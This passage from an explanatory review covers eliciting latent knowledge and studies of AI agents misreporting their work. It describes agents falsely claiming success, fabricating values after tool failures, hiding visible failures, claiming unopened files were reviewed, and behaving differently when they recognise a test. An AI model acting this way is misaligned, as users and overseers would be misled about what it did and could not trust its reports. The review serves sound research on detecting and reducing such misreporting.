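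The second idea comes from imagining a thief who puts a screen showing a fake video in front of the camera. The thief puts the screen up faster in each attempt, until it goes up between two frames and the camera doesn't record it going up. This last attempt is almost the same as the one before, so the direct translator's answer hardly changes, but the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". To use this difference in training, developers need a way to measure how much the world has changed, and the predictor's activations may not provide one.

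The Alignment Research Center looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if it can describe one plausible situation in which the method selects the wrong reporter. These counterexamples therefore don't show that the proposals would usually fail, and several of them need pessimistic assumptions. One proposal was to compress the predictor's state until it contained enough information to answer questions but not enough to predict what a person would see. In theory, simulating human beliefs gives the best compression, but the centre isn't sure that any practical system could do this. It expects a real compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

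Using better evaluators helps only up to a point. If developers train the agent on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping that it will extrapolate to the truth, it might instead learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat more careful than any of them, who could still miss some kinds of tampering. The same could happen if AI assistants help people judge the answers. This would still be an improvement for every question that the better evaluator gets right.

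### Using internal evidence

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internals, and they suggest using such methods for feedback. There is some evidence that a network can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, could usually recover the right answer regardless of the model's output.

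The experiment supports only a limited conclusion because the researchers created the errors themselves and knew the right answers. If developers fit a probe only to questions they can judge, it faces the same ambiguity as the reporter. The truth and the evaluator's opinion coincide on those questions, so the probe may learn to read whichever is easier to find in the activations. On the foggy day, it could report "sunny" by reading the network's representation of what the developers will think.

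Rewarding the agent for agreeing with a probe could make its answers more honest, but it could also change the agent's activations until the probe gives the answer that the evaluator wants. Developers could detect some of these changes with a second probe used only for testing. They could also check whether the agent's choices follow the probe's estimate, as in the test for beliefs described earlier.

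The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a different use of internal evidence. It aims to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. Developers would first identify why the model usually predicts a picture of the diamond, which is that the diamond is there. They would then look for predictions that the model reaches in some other way. Finding one could warn an evaluator not to trust the video, and the AI wouldn't have to explain what had happened. But a harmless change, such as a new camera, might also alter how the model reaches its prediction, so developers would need a way to tell which differences matter.

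Developers can reduce the ambiguity by staging cases in which they know the truth but an ordinary evaluator would be fooled. They could make an installation fail, remove the error message, and reward the agent for reporting the failure. An agent that predicts what someone reading the log would believe does badly on these cases, and so does a probe that tracks that prediction. The agent could still learn to predict the beliefs of someone who knows how the developers staged the test, and would then say "installed" when a real failure had occurred that no one noticed. Staged cases therefore provide the best evidence of honesty when they cover many kinds of concealment and the developers keep some kinds out of training to use as tests.

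## What working agents report about things they did not check

An agent that uses tools usually ends a job with a summary, and many users read nothing else. Suppose a software agent has changed a program but hasn't run the tests, which would fail. The table shows three ways its summary can go wrong.

| Failure | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement | The agent thinks the tests would pass and says so | Running the tests |
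| Dishonesty | The agent thinks the tests would fail and says they would pass | Evidence of what it believed |
| Overclaiming | The agent says it ran the tests and they passed | Its own log |

The agent can't see the test results, but its history shows whether it ran the tests, so the correct probability of "I ran the tests" is 0 or 1. Anyone with the log can catch a false claim without a probe or a scoring rule. The log doesn't show whether the agent lied or just wrote the usual sort of summary without consulting its history.

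### Forecasts of success

Some false reports probably start as misjudgements. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran three models as coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding changes to real software. A second copy of the same model then read the task and the patch (the proposed code change) and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. This second copy could explore the code but not run it. The last column shows how often the second copy would rate a correct patch above a faulty one; random guessing would give 50%.

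| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast | Correct patch rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

For patches that failed, 72% of these forecasts were 0.7 or higher. An agent that asserts whatever it thinks is at least 70% likely could therefore honestly report success on most of its failures. A user who knew the average success rate could correct for the general overconfidence, but would still learn little about which patches worked.

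Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the 72% to 45%. In one case, a reviewer without this instruction gave a one-line addition an 85% chance of being correct because it resembled the surrounding code. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%. But with GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered forecasts for good and bad patches by about the same amount, so the model was no better at telling them apart.

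Forecasts made while the agent was still working were not consistently more informative. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its attempts, and on average it fell more in attempts that succeeded (46 percentage points) than in those that failed (38).

The forecaster in this study was never the copy that wrote the patch, so the results show what a model concludes from reading the work. That may differ from what the working agent believed when it finished.

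### False success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the actual changes to the database they were working on. The main data were 9,876 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a public benchmark, and covered eight families of models. The agents failed in 1,730 of these conversations. In 616 of the failures (36%), the agent claimed success in its last message, for example by announcing a refund that wasn't in the database. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

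These figures do not separate the three failures. Advani's automatic labels depend on the wording of the last message and on whether the database ended up in the required state. An agent that changed the wrong booking and sincerely reported the change could therefore be counted as a false success, even though its log would support its report.

A second benchmark, AppWorld, gives a better indication of overclaiming. Its agents work with simulated apps and finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. The runs most typical of false success consisted largely of calls that read data, with few or none that changed anything. If the task was to send a payment, a log of only read calls contradicts the claim of success. But these runs used older models such as GPT-4o, and the percentage covers only two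 agent designs, because the other two always recorded "success" when they finished.

In tau2-bench, false success made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user could check the system's state independently. Agents may be less likely to claim success falsely when the user can check. Telecom tasks differ in other ways too, and Advani doesn't treat the comparison as causal.

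### Tools that return nothing usable

A tool can also fail without indicating that it failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024 requests for facts held in fictional company systems, such as the balance of an account. The model had to call a tool, and the tool never returned a usable value. An honest response reported this. The study counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it refused and gave an invented reason, such as a policy against disclosing balances.

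The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025 that was well behind the best models by the time of the study. It responded dishonestly to 14.1% of the 688 requests in the main analysis. That analysis excluded another 336 requests for something the tool wasn't designed to provide, because a refusal on those grounds would have been true. The rate of dishonest responses depended mainly on how the tool failed.

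| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| A declared error (server fault or timeout) | 0.0% |
| "OK", with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| "OK", with unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| "OK", with outdated or expired data | 18.6% |
| "OK", without the field requested | 14.0% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The overall 14.1% reflects the design, in which a quarter of the failures were declared. For undeclared failures alone, the average is about 19%.

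The highest rates also need careful interpretation, because Sethi and colleagues count repeating an unusable value as fabrication. They therefore put "The current balance is [REDACTED]" in the same category as "The current balance is $4,182.30". The invented balance is much worse, since the redacted one would hardly mislead anyone. Like the invented birthday discussed earlier, the invented balance could count as honest only on the best-guess view.

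Reporting outdated data is closer to a misjudgement, since the agent may not have realised that the value had expired. An agent that invents a balance can see from its history that it failed to retrieve the amount, yet its claim implies that the lookup succeeded.

### Requiring a status declaration

Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found that none included instructions for handling a failed tool. They then added an instruction to their own prompt requiring the model to write, before answering, whether its retrieval status was OK or FAILED. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%, with 92 of the 688 responses improving and one getting worse.

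Other instructions helped less. Telling the model to verify the tool's result, without giving it an alternative to answering, left 6.5% of responses dishonest. Replacing the original instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify its result left 4.5% dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs an explicit way to report failure. But their status instruction also lists what counts as failure, including some of the failures in the test (empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text), so some of the improvement may come from that list.

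The instruction also worked in three frameworks' own prompts, though less completely. It reduced the rate from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents.

A required declaration is useful to operators because a simple program can read it. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its response was honest more than 99.6% of the time. When it left the declaration out, it fabricated an answer nearly half the time, so a missing declaration is a warning. However, every tool call in the benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The study doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good result.

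### Failures the agent can see

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that agents do not report every failure they can see, although the zero rate for declared errors might suggest that they do. Six models were each given 100 tasks in which a tool had already visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. The models answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people judged all 3,600 responses.

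| Instructions | Falsely claimed success | Made up details | Gave a useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limitations and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The false claims came mostly when the user demanded a choice between options or asked the agent to conceal the failure. In the first three models tested, with ordinary instructions, the rate was 85% for forced choices, also high for requests to conceal, and near zero for requests that were neutral, urgent or mentioned an expected answer. This largely reconciles the result with that of Sethi and colleagues, whose requests put no such pressure on the model. It is also debatable whether an answer to a forced choice is a false claim. Like the referee's call, it may be only the best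 guess the user demanded, but Zhu and colleagues count it as a violation if the available evidence doesn't support it.

The four-part form resembles the status declaration and had a similarly large effect. It cut the rate of false claims from 34% to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 25% to 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Since the form changed several things at once, the study can't show which of them mattered. It also included no successful tool calls, so it too could not detect needless reports of failure.

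*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found much higher rates with agents that had to take several steps. The paper borrows the term "upward deception" from studies of employees who hide bad news from their managers. Its 200 tasks involved simple work with files, and each contained an obstacle. The table averages the results for 11 models from 2024 and 2025.

| Obstacle | Hid the failure | Passed off an invented file as the real one |
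|---|---|---|
| File-reading tools broken | 62.5% | – |
| File lacked the information needed | 76.4% | – |
| File unreadable, but one with a similar name available | 53.6% (used the other file without saying so) | – |
| No tool for downloading the file | 72.0% | 22.3% |
| File to download did not exist | 60.7% | 45.0% |

An agent that openly guessed, or labelled its file as a placeholder, counted as honest. In several logs, the agent searched for a drug dose or an emissions figure, got back "None" or "No results found!", and then gave a specific number with a plausible explanation. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained against deception, always reported when a file didn't exist, but hid the fact that its reading tool was broken 62.5% of the time.

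Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to mention a problem. Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the more deceptive models. The rate of hidden failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5 and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. In a separate test, rates were still 25% to 50% with explicit instructions not to guess and to report anything unusual.

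### Files that nobody opened

In these studies, something outside the agent's control prevented it from finishing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) instead tested agents on work they could complete. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each involves reviewing a set of files small enough to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompts asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review.

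Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, in 1,140 runs. They counted a file as opened if the agent's tool output contained even one line unique to that file. Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. A language model then compared each agent's final report with the list of files it had opened.

| Report after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
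|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, which gives a total of 80.4%. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Only the first group overclaimed, because silence about a file doesn't contradict the log. Silence can still mislead, since a user who asked the agent to review every file will probably assume it did. Models differed in whether they more often overclaimed or stayed silent. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in 66%.

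An agent's history shows which files it has opened, so a false claim to have read a file can't be blamed on missing evidence, as a false prediction that the tests would pass might be. The agent didn't have to interpret noisy observations or estimate a probability to know whether it had opened the file.

The claims also concealed mistakes. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that opened every file missed 32% of them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

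The measure does not count an agent as an overclaimer if it opens every file, reads a few lines of each and claims a thorough review. In 18% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines. The measure also does not assess whether the agent's findings are right, and it provides no evidence about what the agent believed or intended.

Some agents delegate reading to subagents, which are copies of a model that work on part of the job and report back. Smyth and colleagues add the subagents' actions to the main agent's record, so their method can treat a fact hidden from the main agent as one it knew. The main agent may have seen only the subagents' summaries, and if a subagent falsely says that it read everything, the main agent may sincerely repeat the claim. Delegation can't explain most of the problem, though. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models,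 the researchers either required or prohibited delegation, and the GPT models misled the user in nearly all their incomplete reviews under both conditions.

The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, so these percentages don't describe agents' work in general. For ordinary use, they cite a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.6% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour, not 22.6% of all sessions.

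### Evidence of dishonesty

It is harder to show that an agent believed one thing and reported another. The logs in which "None" appears before a confident number come close to showing this. Anthropic also describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as more willing than its other recent models to assert claims it knows to be false when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) calls for it.

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, gave agents a reason to mislead without telling them to. Each agent arranged work assignments for an employee, and private messages revealed that she wanted to avoid a colleague because of harassment. When others asked the agent to explain its choices, it couldn't give the real reason without breaking a confidence. Of 135 agents, all based on open-weight models, that tried to keep the two apart, 107 gave a false or misleading reason. Some said the employee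 was well suited to another task after reading a message in which she said she was unprepared for it. These agents were justifying a choice, not reporting finished work. Even here, it is unclear what they believed, because in their written reasoning they often acknowledged evidence against a claim and then concluded that the claim wasn't false.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, studied the activations of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters as the models worked on tasks from Guo and colleagues and on similar tasks that could be completed. A probe trained on these activations identified false completion reports better than language models acting as judges. When the probe detected a high risk of a false report, the system prompted the agent to check its claims against its history, which reduced false reports by 40.6% on average.

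This suggests that the agents could often have corrected their reports from what they had already seen, but it doesn't show that they knew the reports were false. All the false reports came from tasks with an obstacle, so the probe may partly detect the obstacle itself. Information in the activations also need not be a belief that guides what the agent says, as with the internal and verbal beliefs discussed earlier.

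### What the laboratories report

Developers now test for this behaviour, and some of their figures are much lower. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model) lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of all its runs. The two tests use different tasks, and a low rate on one evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate on the other.

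OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. That figure covers all kinds of misbehaviour, so it isn't a rate of false completion claims. According to the model's system card, Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, which could account for some of the reduction.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own analysis, which found that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse.

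### Why agents misreport

Poor inference can explain why agents misjudge whether a patch works, but it is a weak explanation for false claims about their own actions. The contrast between declared and undeclared errors in the study by Sethi and colleagues and the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured both support the explanation that agents misreport because they fail to infer that something has gone wrong. If that were the only cause, agents would report plain failures honestly. But the agents in the upward-deception study hid failures after receiving error messages, and those in OverclaimBench needed no inference to know which files they had opened.

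Prompts that offer no way to report failure explain a different part of the evidence. Status declarations, the four-part form and the removal of fixed answer formats all reduced false reports without changing the agents' tool results, so many of these agents could have reported the failure from the start. OverclaimBench is the main evidence that this explanation is incomplete. Its prompts asked what the review covered, so an agent could easily have written "I didn't open these files", but most agents with gaps to report didn't report them.

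Training that rewards apparent success would explain why false reports persist when the failure is plain and the agent is free to admit it. Lang and colleagues predict this deceptive inflation when an evaluator sees less than the agent. Advani provides some indirect support, finding that language models acting as judges tended to accept confident closing messages whether or not the task was complete, and that none was much better than chance at telling false success from real success. Training on rewards from such judges would favour confident claims. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 94% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench.

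None of these studies varied the reward during training, so the evidence for this explanation is still circumstantial. Smyth and colleagues suggest an alternative: the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Graders would then have had no false reports to penalize, even if they saw everything. Developers could compare the two explanations by training copies of one model on the same long tasks, with graders who see either the full log or only the final report. If rewarding appearances causes overclaiming, the copy graded only on its reports should overclaim more. If easy training tasks are the cause, training on long tasks with graders who see the full log should remove most of the overclaiming.

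An agent may also lose track of what it did during a long job. Asking a neutral question afterwards, as the MASK benchmark does, would help to identify these cases. The question could be "Which files did you open?" Smyth and colleagues avoided such questions because asking them might reveal to the agent that the job was a test.

Operators can prevent many overclaims without knowing their cause by having a program extract the list of opened files or completed test runs from the log and attach it to the agent's report. But a program can't determine from the log whether an untested patch works, so the user still has to rely on the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to work. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, those estimates were far too high.
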